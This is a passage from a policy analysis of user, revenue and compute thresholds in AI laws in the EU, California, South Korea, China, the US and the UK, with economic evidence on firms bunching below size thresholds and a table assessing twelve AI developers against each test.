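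Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) opposed the user tier. It argued that user numbers change over time and are unknown until after release, and it questioned how to count the users of a model built into many other companies' products. It added that a model with few users could still have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Google had an obvious interest in defeating a tier that would probably have covered its own products, but the objections are sound. It wanted performance tests instead, with the details set in voluntary codes, which would have left developers much of the say over who was covered.

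### The Stanford case for demonstrated impact

Rishi Bommasani, later a lead author of the California report on frontier AI, took nearly the opposite view. In a proposal published on 1 December 2023 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023), he and four colleagues argued that governments should scrutinise a model because of its impact on society. All foundation models would have had to meet transparency requirements. More demanding duties, such as outside audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), would have applied only once a model had shown significant impact.

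They did not choose a figure. Too little was known about how widely people used each model, so they wanted the law to state the principle and the EU's new AI Office to set the threshold and change it quickly. They suggested seven possible measures, which differ in how easily an official could obtain them:

| Measure of impact | Where the number would come from |
|---|---|
| Customers who pay for the model | The developer, which already knows it |
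| High-risk applications built on the model; their combined users; the number of high-risk fields they cover | A public register, if the provider of each high-risk application declared which model it used |
| All applications built on the model; their combined users; queries to the model | Developers and distributors together, or active monitoring by officials |

The measures in the middle row seem the most useful. "High-risk" in the AI Act means uses such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit, so these counts reflect both how many people a model affects and how much is at stake for them, while a count of registered businesses reflects neither.

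The proposal's weakness is that a model's impact becomes clear only after people have begun to use it. Stanford CRFM offered the plan as a compromise among the negotiators, not as ideal regulation, and accepted that other measures might be needed if no good measure of impact was ready by 2025 or 2026. According to Bommasani's California report, such measures were still not ready in 2025.

### Eight days in the negotiations

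The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which Spain circulated on 28 November, no longer had a separate tier for widely used systems. Instead, it made the number of users a second way for a model to enter the systemic-risk class, with a threshold of 10,000 business users. That figure is still in Annex XIII and probably comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which also uses it. By 6 December, a new draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), had removed the user criterion and cut the compute threshold to a tenth of its previous level.

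| | 28 November draft | 6 December draft | Act in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Can reach alone put a model in the class? | Yes, presumed at 10,000 business users | No | No, but the Commission can weigh it |
| Must the developer report reaching 10,000? | Yes, within two weeks | No | No |

The negotiators ended up with roughly the reverse of the Stanford plan. They wrote a compute figure into the law and left impact to the Commission's discretion.

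The change also left awkward wording. In the November draft, officials could designate a model with "capabilities or impact equivalent" to those in the two conditions above, one on capabilities and one on reach. The final Act keeps the reference to equivalent impact, but the condition it refers to now covers only capabilities. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm.

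This matters for a model that is popular but technically ordinary. The Commission could argue that its impact is equivalent to that of a more advanced model. The developer could reply that the risk doesn't come from high-impact capabilities, so it isn't systemic risk. The developer's argument looks fairly strong, and the Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on the model's capabilities as well as its reach.

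### Open models and the use of the power

Counting registered users works only for models that people access through an account. If 40,000 European firms download an open model and run it on their own servers, the developer may have no registered users. The download site may require accounts, but those users are registered with the site, not the developer, and many of them will never run the model. A rival that sells access to a similar model through its website meets the threshold with 10,000 customers.

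The user count therefore fails for open models, which designation would affect the most. The Act exempts their developers from some documentation duties, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

Stanford CRFM compared measuring an open model's use to measuring a scientific paper's readership. Authors can't see who reads their papers, but anyone can count the citations. Officials could similarly count an open model's uses if application developers had to declare which models they used. This would add little work for high-risk applications, whose providers have to register them in an EU database anyway. Extending it to every firm that runs an open model would require a great deal of paperwork, and it would still miss people who used the model privately or illegally.

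It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII. It has had limited need to, because the most widely used models have probably passed 10²⁵ operations and are already in the class. The reach criteria would matter mainly for a small, efficient model that became very popular. The Commission has also had the power to enforce the rules on models only since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the first test of this power came from incidents at AI laboratories.

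The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII, so it could give more weight to a model's reach without new legislation. For example, it could add a figure for end users or count the applications built on an open model. The recital also allows thresholds to reflect the number of users a model "may affect", which would let officials act on a forecast of user numbers.

### One million users and California's labelling law

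California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start date to 2 August 2026.

A covered company must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio that its system makes, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. The law does not apply to text. The company must also let users add a visible label, and must offer a free tool that detects its own system's output. Companies that license the system to others must require them by contract to keep the labelling function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the function. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts as a separate violation.

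A user threshold suits this law because the harm comes from the total amount of unlabelled material that people see. Suppose one image generator has 5 million users and another has 20,000, and each user makes ten images a month. The large generator produces 50 million images and the small one 200,000, so a law that covers only the large one still requires labels on 99.6% of the images. This reasoning doesn't apply to a law against biological weapons, because the remaining 0.4% might include the one case that matters.

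A law can also delay the labelling duty until an image generator has many users. A generator that starts labelling when it reaches a million users will already have released some unlabelled images, but usually far fewer than it will make later.

User thresholds are weakest against deliberate deception. Someone who wants to pass off a fake video as real can use a small generator or an open model, and a single fake can reach millions of people even if few people use the tool that made it. Labels might even help the deceiver, because viewers who get used to seeing them on AI-made videos may assume that a video without one is genuine. AB 853 addresses part of this problem by requiring large online platforms, from 2027, to show users the origin data that a file carries, but this does not help with files that never had such data.

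SB 942 is also vague about how to count users. It requires the system to be accessible in California but does not expressly require the million users to be there, so the natural reading is a worldwide total. It doesn't specify how to count someone who visits on two devices, or whether users of a licensee's app count toward the total of the company that made the model. A company with 900,000 users on its own site and 5 million through licensees could argue that it is exempt.

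### South Korea's local representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses size for a different purpose. An AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year;
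- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf, such as by filing the results of safety measures and asking officials whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI. The law treats the representative's violations as the company's own.

The Act's size conditions only identify foreign companies with enough business in South Korea to justify requiring a local contact, and they don't measure danger. A Korean company with 10 million daily users doesn't need a representative because officials can already contact it directly. The Act's substantive duties have separate triggers. For example, safety duties for the most powerful models depend on training compute.

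An either-or test is sensible for that purpose. The user condition covers a free service that earns nothing in South Korea, and the revenue conditions cover a company that sells expensive software to a few large customers. The test will also cover some companies that hardly matter, such as a foreign manufacturer with large sales and one minor AI product for Korean customers. But that mistake costs the company only a local agent's fee, which is trivial for a company of that size.

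A daily average is much harder to reach than a monthly total. If the typical user opens an app six days out of 30, the app needs about 5 million monthly users to average one million a day. Counting users only at the end of the previous year also causes a delay like the one in SB 53. A free service that arrives in January and has 3 million daily users by March may not need a representative until the following year.

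South Korea's duty to appoint a local representative is meant to make the law easier to enforce against foreign companies, but the duty itself is hard to enforce against them. The maximum fine for not appointing a representative is 30 million won, about $20,000, and officials would have to collect it from a company with no office in the country. Large companies that care about their reputation will comply, but a small foreign service that generally ignores Korean law has little reason to.

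### Security assessments for AI companions in China

China's rules on human-like AI use much lower numbers and address a harm that becomes serious with fewer users. They cover services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, such as an AI girlfriend or a virtual friend for elderly people. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment in December 2025. It required a provider to do a security assessment and report it to the provincial authorities once the service had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The figures in the final rule may differ.

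The two numbers apply to different kinds of service. Many people sign up for an app and abandon it, so a provider with a million registered accounts may have only a fraction of them active in any month. An app with 100,000 active users may have people who talk to it for hours every day. The draft's assessment was to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they used the service, as well as how the provider recognised users in danger and what it did for them.

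A low user threshold makes sense for emotional dependence. If 5% of a companion app's 100,000 users came to depend on it in a harmful way, 5,000 people would be harmed. A general assistant that had this effect on only 0.1% of its users would need 5 million users to harm as many. A single threshold for both services would be too high for the companion app or too low for the assistant.

The draft also required a provider to carry out an assessment when it launched a human-like service, and again if new technology changed the service substantially, regardless of its user numbers. The user figures therefore worked as a second check, after the service had grown. This is a good answer to the complaint that user numbers trigger regulation too late, but even a tiny provider has to pay for the first assessment.

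### A much lower floor in an American bill

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in December 2023, would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers must disclose about their models, including where the training data came from. It covered models with more than 100,000 monthly outputs or more than 30,000 monthly users, a lower threshold for ordinary users than in the Californian and Korean laws or the Chinese draft. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

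The output threshold would nearly always have determined whether a service was covered. At 20 requests each a day, 170 people produce 102,000 outputs in a 30-day month. A service with 30,000 users passes 100,000 outputs if each user makes four requests a month. The thresholds would therefore have excluded hobbyists, students and experiments, and covered almost every commercial model.

That is reasonable if complying with the duty costs little and the information is useful whatever the developer's size. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model was trained on its articles has the same interest in a small developer's model as in a large one's. An annual outside audit would be much harder to justify at this level.

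| Rule | User figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users; no figure for end users | The Commission may weigh it when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk |
| California, SB 942 | More than 1 million a month | Labels and a detection tool |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 1 million a day, or either revenue condition | A local representative |
| China, December 2025 draft | 1 million registered or 100,000 active a month | A security assessment |
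| US bill of 2023 | More than 30,000 a month, or more than 100,000 outputs | Disclosure about the model and its training |

### Which harms grow with the number of users

For many harms, multiplying the number of users by the likelihood and severity of harm to each one gives a rough estimate of the total. These harms include deception by unlabelled images, dependence on AI companions, bad medical advice and biased answers. A user count is a sensible trigger for regulating them, provided that legislators set a lower threshold where harm to each user is more likely or more severe, as the Chinese draft did for companions.

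The harm from a market-wide failure can grow faster than the number of users. If 10,000 firms each use a different AI tool, and each tool fails independently on one day in 1,000, about ten firms have a failure on an average day, and their customers can go elsewhere. If all 10,000 use the same, equally reliable model, the average is still ten firms a day, but about once every three years all of them stop working on the same day. A security flaw in a shared model, or a systematic error in how it judges loan applications, would also affect all the firms together. This is the best argument for counting business users, and it would be stronger if the count gave more weight to banks, hospitals and power companies than to freelancers.

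Other harms, such as catastrophic misuse by a few people, depend little on how many people use a model. Google accepted that wider use might make harm from known risks more likely, but argued that the risk comes from harmful capabilities. A model that advises the operators of a power grid might have only a dozen users, but one bad answer could leave millions of people without electricity.

A user count can trigger a duty only after release, unless officials act on a forecast. This delay is tolerable for harms that build up gradually, because most of the harm is still to come when the service crosses the threshold. But if an open model can help someone make a weapon, a duty that begins when 10,000 businesses are using it comes too late, because people all over the world already have copies that the developer can't recall.

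## How firms have responded to size thresholds in other laws

Nobody has had time to study how developers respond to size thresholds in AI law. SB 53's revenue test took effect only in January 2026, and most of the others are newer or still proposals. Economists have studied older thresholds for employers, listed companies and banks, looking in particular for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold.

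### French employers and the fiftieth worker

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these laws using data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007.

Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of laws that apply to firms with 50 or more workers. They used an economic model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the laws, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. With the laws, some firms that would have grown slightly past 50 workers stop at 49, which leaves a bulge below the threshold and a gap above it. The bulge and the gap indicate how much firms will give up to avoid the laws. The researchers found that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

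For a firm with 50 workers, 2.3% of the wage bill is slightly more than one worker's pay. Hiring the fiftieth worker therefore costs about as much as hiring two. A firm that stays at 49 gives up only the profit it would have made from one more worker, so stopping there is often sensible.

The cost to the whole economy is much less certain. In a 2013 version of the study, which used fewer years of data, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely and more than 5% if wages could not fall. In both cases, workers lost the most and small firms gained the most.

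### Listed companies and the $75 million line

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company to assess its internal financial controls and have an outside auditor confirm the assessment. The audit requirement applies only to companies with a "public float" of at least $75 million (Dharmapala 2016, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*). Public float is the market value of the shares that insiders don't own. Between 2003 and 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed all of Section 404 for companies below that threshold.

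*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) reports that some of these companies took steps to stay small. Compared with a control group, they invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. A company with a float of $80 million could get below the threshold by buying back $6 million of shares from outsiders, or by letting its share price fall by 7%.

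Firms thus adjust whatever the law measures. French firms hired fewer people, and American companies held down the value of their own shares. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) identifies borrowing as another possible response, because raising money by issuing new shares would add to the float.

Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) used the postponement as a natural experiment. Companies just above and just below $75 million are much alike, but only those above had to comply at once. Iliev found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively, but it also imposed costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

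Those companies therefore had good reason to avoid the rule, but this doesn't show that the rule was a mistake. Market value measures what shareholders gain and lose, and it would be an even worse way to judge AI safety rules, which mainly protect people who own no shares in the developer. The exemption also had a drawback, since companies that stayed below the threshold produced worse financial reports than companies moderately above it, according to a study cited in Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017).

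### Banks that slow down, then merge

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set several thresholds based on a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, a bank had to run stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. At $50 billion, it came under closer supervision and had to write a yearly plan for how it could be wound down in an orderly way if it failed.

After Congress announced the $10 billion threshold, banks approaching it grew more slowly, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and earned a lower return on their assets. They then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Marsh and Jacobs, in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, similarly found that some banks near a key threshold slowed their growth while others grew faster through mergers.

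A fixed compliance cost gives firms a reason to merge. A bank with $10.1 billion in assets has nearly the same new compliance costs as one with $15 billion, so a bank that is going to cross the threshold is better off crossing it by a wide margin. An AI threshold could have the same effect. A small lab facing its first outside audit might prefer to sell to a company that already has a compliance department, which would leave fewer independent developers.

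There is much less evidence from the higher bank thresholds. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported anecdotes about banks that stayed just below $50 billion or $250 billion, or waited to cross until they could do so through a large merger. It found no systematic evidence either way because so few banks were near those sizes. Frontier AI has the same problem, since only a handful of companies train the largest models.

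In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to keep such rules for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Banks near $50 billion no longer had a reason to limit their growth, but much larger banks were also freed from requirements that had applied automatically. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. Whether the old rules would have saved it is disputed.

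Inflation also makes a fixed dollar threshold stricter, even if lawmakers don't change it. Marsh and Jacobs found that inflation has accounted for more of banks' growth since the pandemic, so a bank can reach a threshold without growing in real terms.

### When an exemption is worth having

Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* sets out the usual argument for exempting small firms, which is that compliance has a fixed cost, as described earlier, while the benefit of regulating a firm generally rises with its size. If a rule costs every company $5 million a year and prevents harm worth 1% of the company's revenue, it is worth applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

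Kaplow adds that firms change their size in response to the exemption. In his model, every unit a firm produces harms other people. Regulation reduces the harm per unit but doesn't eliminate it, and a regulated firm pays a fixed cost plus a cost for each unit. The regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is, and regulates only firms that produce more than a set amount.

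The most efficient firms produce more than the threshold and pay for compliance. The least efficient would stay below it even without the rule. Those in between could profitably produce more, but they stop exactly at the threshold to avoid the rule.

If the legislature raises the threshold slightly, some regulated firms cut their output to the new threshold and stop complying, while firms already at the old threshold expand. The effect on society is the sum of the two changes:

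change in welfare = firms that drop × (hQ − HE) + extra output at the threshold × (price − production cost − H)

Here h is the harm from each regulated unit, and H is the greater harm from each exempt unit. Q is a firm's output before it dropped, and E is the threshold.

Exempting a firm does the least damage when the regulation doesn't work very well. Suppose a regulated firm makes 150 units that each do $1 of harm, or $150 in total. It cuts output to 100 units to qualify for an exemption, and without regulation each unit does $2 of harm, or $200 in total. The exemption has increased harm by $50. If regulation had only reduced the harm to $1.50 a unit, the firm would have done $225 of harm before cutting output, and the exemption would have reduced harm by $25.

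The formula does not include the cost of compliance, even though that cost is the usual reason for an exemption. A firm that is only just willing to cut output to get below the threshold saves as much on compliance as it loses in profit, so the only net effect on society is the change in harm. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they affect which firms cut output. Kaplow shows that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher threshold, and that having no exemption can be best, however expensive compliance is.

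In this model, bunching can be useful even when a rule is so expensive that every large firm shrinks to avoid it and none has to comply, because the firms then produce less of something harmful.

That benefit depends on harm rising with output, which is reasonable to assume for a polluting factory but much less so for catastrophic misuse of a frontier model. A laboratory that holds its revenue at $500 million still has the same model, so its lower sales do not offset the precautions it no longer has to take. Bradford's assumption that the benefit of regulation rises with size fails for the same reason.

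The remaining argument for a revenue exemption is that some small developers would close, or never start, if they had to comply. Kaplow points out that closures are not a pure loss, because the firms that close are the least productive and create the least value relative to the harm they do. This reasoning is less convincing for AI, where a company may have little revenue only because it is new.

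### Why small firms can do more harm

Small firms sometimes cause much more than their share of harm, partly because the law exempts them. Kaplow gives the example of China, where officials regulated small manufacturers less strictly than large ones and later decided to shut down small businesses that contributed a vastly disproportionate amount of the country's water pollution. In the United States, some production moved to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited, and air quality worsened.

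Fines and lawsuits also deter small firms less. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a firm with $10 million in assets stands to lose little more from causing $1 billion of damage than from causing $10 million. A small firm may also have no reputation to lose. Kaplow notes the irony that this is a standard argument for regulating firms before they cause harm, yet legislators often exempt the firms it applies to most.

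Under both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the companies least able to compensate victims are exempt from fines as well as from the heavier duties. The argument has limits, though, because a catastrophe could also exceed the assets of the largest AI company, and a small laboratory that can train a frontier model must have raised a great deal of money, which it could lose.

### The dispute over Britain's Online Safety Act

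British legislators tried to write the Online Safety Act 2023 so that it could treat a small, dangerous service as strictly as a large one. The Act covers more than 100,000 websites and apps, all of which must deal with illegal content and, where relevant, protect children. "Category 1" services have the most demanding extra duties, such as letting adults filter out users who have not verified their identity.

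In July 2023 the House of Lords passed an amendment by Baroness Morgan that changed one word, from "and" to "or". It allowed ministers to base Category 1 on a service's features or on its number of users, where the bill had required both. The government of the day accepted it. But the regulations that ministers made in February 2025 still require a large number of users. A service is in Category 1 if it has either:

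- more than 34 million monthly users in the UK and a system that recommends content; or
- more than 7 million, a recommender system and a way for users to forward or share content.

The figures are about half and a tenth of the British population. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had recommended them and expected 12 to 16 services to qualify.

Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), the record of a House of Commons committee, contains most of the arguments against these thresholds. The Conservative MP Jeremy Wright warned that harmful content could move from large sites to smaller ones to escape regulation. Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party wanted Category 1 to include suicide forums and the message board 4chan. She compared such sites to piercing studios, which must meet hygiene rules even though few people get piercings. Another MP observed that the user figure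 is a six-month average, so a platform could delete some accounts to get below the threshold.

Ministers gave two different reasons for leaving small but risky services out of Category 1. In the Commons, Feryal Clark said the Act gave the government no power to include them, because the category had to reflect how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. The Secretary of State had said the same in a written statement, and Wright had already disputed it, arguing that ministers had to take the spread of content into account but could also consider other things. Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) records Baroness Jones telling the Lords that the government had looked for a workable way to include such services and had not found one. She feared that a threshold without user numbers would cover hundreds of small, harmless sites.

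Baroness Jones's answer is better. Blackman's proposal to cover every service with livestreaming, for instance, would include a village church that streams its worship on its own app. A general rule is hard to write, but that doesn't prevent naming individual sites after an investigation, as the European Commission can do with AI models. Clark said the Act did not let ministers hand such decisions to another body. The Lords passed a motion of regret by 86 votes to 55, according to UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), but the motion did not stop the regulations.

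Small sites still have the basic duties, and Ofcom can fine any covered service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom also set up a taskforce for small but risky services. This lower tier is much stronger than SB 53's because it requires real precautions and carries penalties.

The thresholds could also have covered Wikipedia, which almost nobody considered dangerous. It has about 26 million monthly users in the UK, and its tool that sorts new articles for volunteers to check might count as a recommender system. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in court. It argued that readers could not filter out unverified editors because several people often write a single sentence. It also objected to counting users without considering how long they spend on a site, because people spend about 18 minutes a month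 on Wikipedia and 32 hours on the sites of Meta or Google's parent company.

Wikimedia told the court that it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers to get below the threshold of 7 million users, according to the judgment in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025). Few companies would consider this, but Wikimedia is a charity and doesn't depend on selling advertisements to its readers. A developer that gives its AI model away might be just as willing to limit its user numbers.

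The judge dismissed the case in August 2025 but warned that the ruling did not give a "green light" to rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. In July 2026 Ofcom decided that Wikipedia was not in Category 1. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), one of Wikimedia's lawyers, writes in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* that the decision rests on a novel reading of the law and could change.

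Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists 11 services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok and WhatsApp, and puts Wikipedia on a watch list, which carries no extra duties. ChatGPT's search function is in a separate category for search engines with more than 7 million users. Ofcom says this listing does not extend the duties to the rest of the chatbot, but the European Commission has left that question open.

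Adding features to the user count was meant to make the threshold track risk more closely, but most large services recommend content in some way, so the condition excluded few of them. Small sites still fell outside the threshold, whatever their features, because they had too few users.

### How likely bunching is in AI

The earlier calculation for SB 53 assumed heavier duties that cost $5 million a year. The table extends it to more expensive duties, again for a company that keeps half of each extra dollar as profit:

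| Yearly cost of the duties | Staying at $500 million pays if revenue would otherwise be below | Time to grow past that point if revenue doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (publishing documents) | $510 million | 10 days |
| $50 million (a demanding licence) | $600 million | 3 months |
| $250 million (a licence that delays new models) | $1 billion | 1 year |

The costs are invented, and the calculation exaggerates the incentive to stay below the threshold because it leaves out the future customers a company loses when it stops growing. Bunching at SB 53's revenue threshold should therefore be weak. An AI company that holds its revenue at $500 million may give up most of its value, while a French firm loses very little by staying at 49 workers.

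Licensing would change this if it delayed new products. A law that made only large developers liable for the harm their models cause would also change it, because the possible cost would be enormous. Kaplow cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries exposed to liability. A developer might likewise put its riskiest work in a separate company, although the affiliate rules and legal tests described earlier would make that harder.

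Putting many duties at the same threshold also strengthens the incentive to stay below it. Nicoletti, who has studied how banks respond to asset thresholds, told Knowledge at Wharton that regulators should consider this when deciding whether to attach several requirements to one threshold. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of $500 million in revenue, so a growing developer takes on the heavier duties of all three states at once. The duties overlap, which limits the extra cost, but Illinois's yearly audit is a substantial addition.

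Bunching is much more likely where a law depends on the size of a single training run, because a developer chooses that size and can change it at the last minute, whereas revenue depends on customers. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to 0.99 × 10²⁶, just below the usual threshold. Even at the slowest rate of efficiency gain cited earlier, a factor of 3 a year, better methods would make up for the 6% loss of compute in about three weeks. Cutting revenue by a similar proportion, from $530 million to $500 million, would cost the company $15 million in profit every year.

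Car makers face a similar choice. Kaplow cites simulations in which they build larger vehicles because fuel-economy standards are looser for those vehicles. Few AI developers would give up a training run ten times the size of the threshold to avoid publishing a report, but a developer planning a run just above the threshold has little reason not to shrink it.

Bunching below a threshold would be hard to prove among AI developers. Better algorithms would also explain why most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so this is not evidence of bunching. Statistical tests need many firms or models near the threshold, and frontier AI has few of either. A regulator would need to see the original plan for a training run and the developer's reasons for changing it.

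## Twelve developers measured against each test

Frontier AI has too few developers for statistical analysis, so this section checks twelve developers individually. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have the most computing power. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot release open models. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both started by former leaders of OpenAI, have raised billions of dollars and sold little. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and Midjourney, which makes images, have many users and smaller models.

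### What each developer earns, spends and trains

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most reliable financial figures. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* relies on audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. It puts OpenAI's research and development spending at $7.81 billion in 2024, and TechSpot gives $19.18 billion for 2025. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Most figures for the smaller companies are older announcements or press estimates, which allow only rough judgments about whether a company meets each test.

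| Developer | Revenue in 2025 | AI spending, or funds raised | Largest known training run (operations) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $27 billion on research in 2024 and 2025 | At least 1.2 × 10²⁶ (GPT-4.5, estimate) | 185.6 million in the EU for ChatGPT search (September 2026) |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $29 billion on computing, January 2024 to September 2026 | Perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ or more (outside guesses) | About 40 million customers worldwide |
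| Google | About $400 billion | Far above $10 billion | Not published | Over 1 billion a month for the Gemini app (August 2026) |
| Meta | About $200 billion | Far above $10 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1, 2024) | About 1 billion a month for Meta AI (May 2025) |
| xAI | Over $10 billion with SpaceX | Probably above $10 billion | About 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, estimate) | Many through the social network X |
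| Mistral | Probably below $500 million | At least €1.7 billion raised | Probably below 10²⁶ | Probably over 1 million |
| DeepSeek | Not established | Not established | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ (V3, 2024, from its size and training data) | Tens of millions (early 2025) |
| Moonshot | Not established | Not established | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ (Kimi K3, rough estimate) | Millions (2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | None | At least $3 billion raised by April 2025 | Not published | None |
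| Thinking Machines | Little | At least $2 billion raised by July 2025 | Not published | Mostly developers |
| Character.AI | Tens of millions of dollars (estimate) | Not established | Probably far below 10²⁶ | About 20 million a month (2025) |
| Midjourney | About $200 million in 2023 (estimate) | Took no outside investment | Probably far below 10²⁶ | About 20 million registered on Discord |

Anthropic's $29 billion covers computing and infrastructure from 2024 through September 2026. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports $7.33 billion for 2025, roughly triple the 2024 amount. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The total includes the cost of serving customers. If 60% of it went to research, as estimates for 2025 suggest, Anthropic spent about $17 billion on computing for research,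 excluding salaries.

The training figures are the least reliable, because laboratories keep them secret from competitors. One of the two main ways outsiders estimate them is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran. Epoch AI's lowest assumptions for GPT-4.5 were 40,000 chips for 90 days, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations with the formula used earlier for SB 1047.

*My picture of the present in AI*, on LessWrong, uses the same method to estimate 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The estimate assumes that about 200,000 H100s, or similar chips, ran for three months in 8-bit arithmetic. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. One month in 16-bit arithmetic would give about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the same month with only 50,000 chips would give 5 × 10²⁵, half the usual threshold.

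The other way starts from the model. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters and Moonshot doubled the training data, the training run took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations with a model of that size.

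A company's stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Even xAI would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five days if it could use all its chips for one model. But Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below that amount of training computation.

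Even well-informed outsiders can greatly misjudge how much computation a model's training took. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first training of its Opus 4 models. After the company's statement in December 2026, he wrote on backslashN's forum page that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably taken fewer than 10²⁶.

### Which tests cover which developers

The next table applies six tests based on money or users as of early December 2026. A column before the tests shows whether each developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Where a cell has two answers, the first is for the financial test alone, and the second also requires a model above 10²⁶ operations, as the law or bill does. "Probably" marks an answer that relies on estimates, and a question mark means the figures are not enough to decide.

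| Developer | Model above 10²⁶ | $100 million run | $500 million revenue | $1 billion a year on research | FRONTIER Act tier | 45 million EU users | 1 million monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably | Probably / probably | Yes / probably | Yes | Very large / probably very large | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably | Probably / probably | Yes / probably | Yes | Very large / probably very large | Not designated | Yes |
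| Google | Probably | Probably / probably | Yes / probably | Yes | Very large / probably very large | Through Search | Yes |
| Meta | ? | ? / ? | Yes / ? | Yes | Very large / ? | Through Facebook and Instagram | Yes |
| xAI | Probably | Probably / probably | Yes / probably | Probably | Probably very large / probably very large | Through X | Yes |
| Mistral | Probably not | Probably not / probably not | Probably not / probably not | ? | ? / probably none | Not designated | Probably |
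| DeepSeek | Probably not | Probably not / probably not | ? / probably not | ? | ? / probably none | Not designated | Yes |
| Moonshot | Probably not | Probably not / probably not | ? / probably not | ? | ? / probably none | Not designated | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | ? | ? / ? | No / no | ? | None / base at most | No | No |
| Thinking Machines | ? | ? / ? | Probably not / probably not | ? | ? / ? | No | Probably not |
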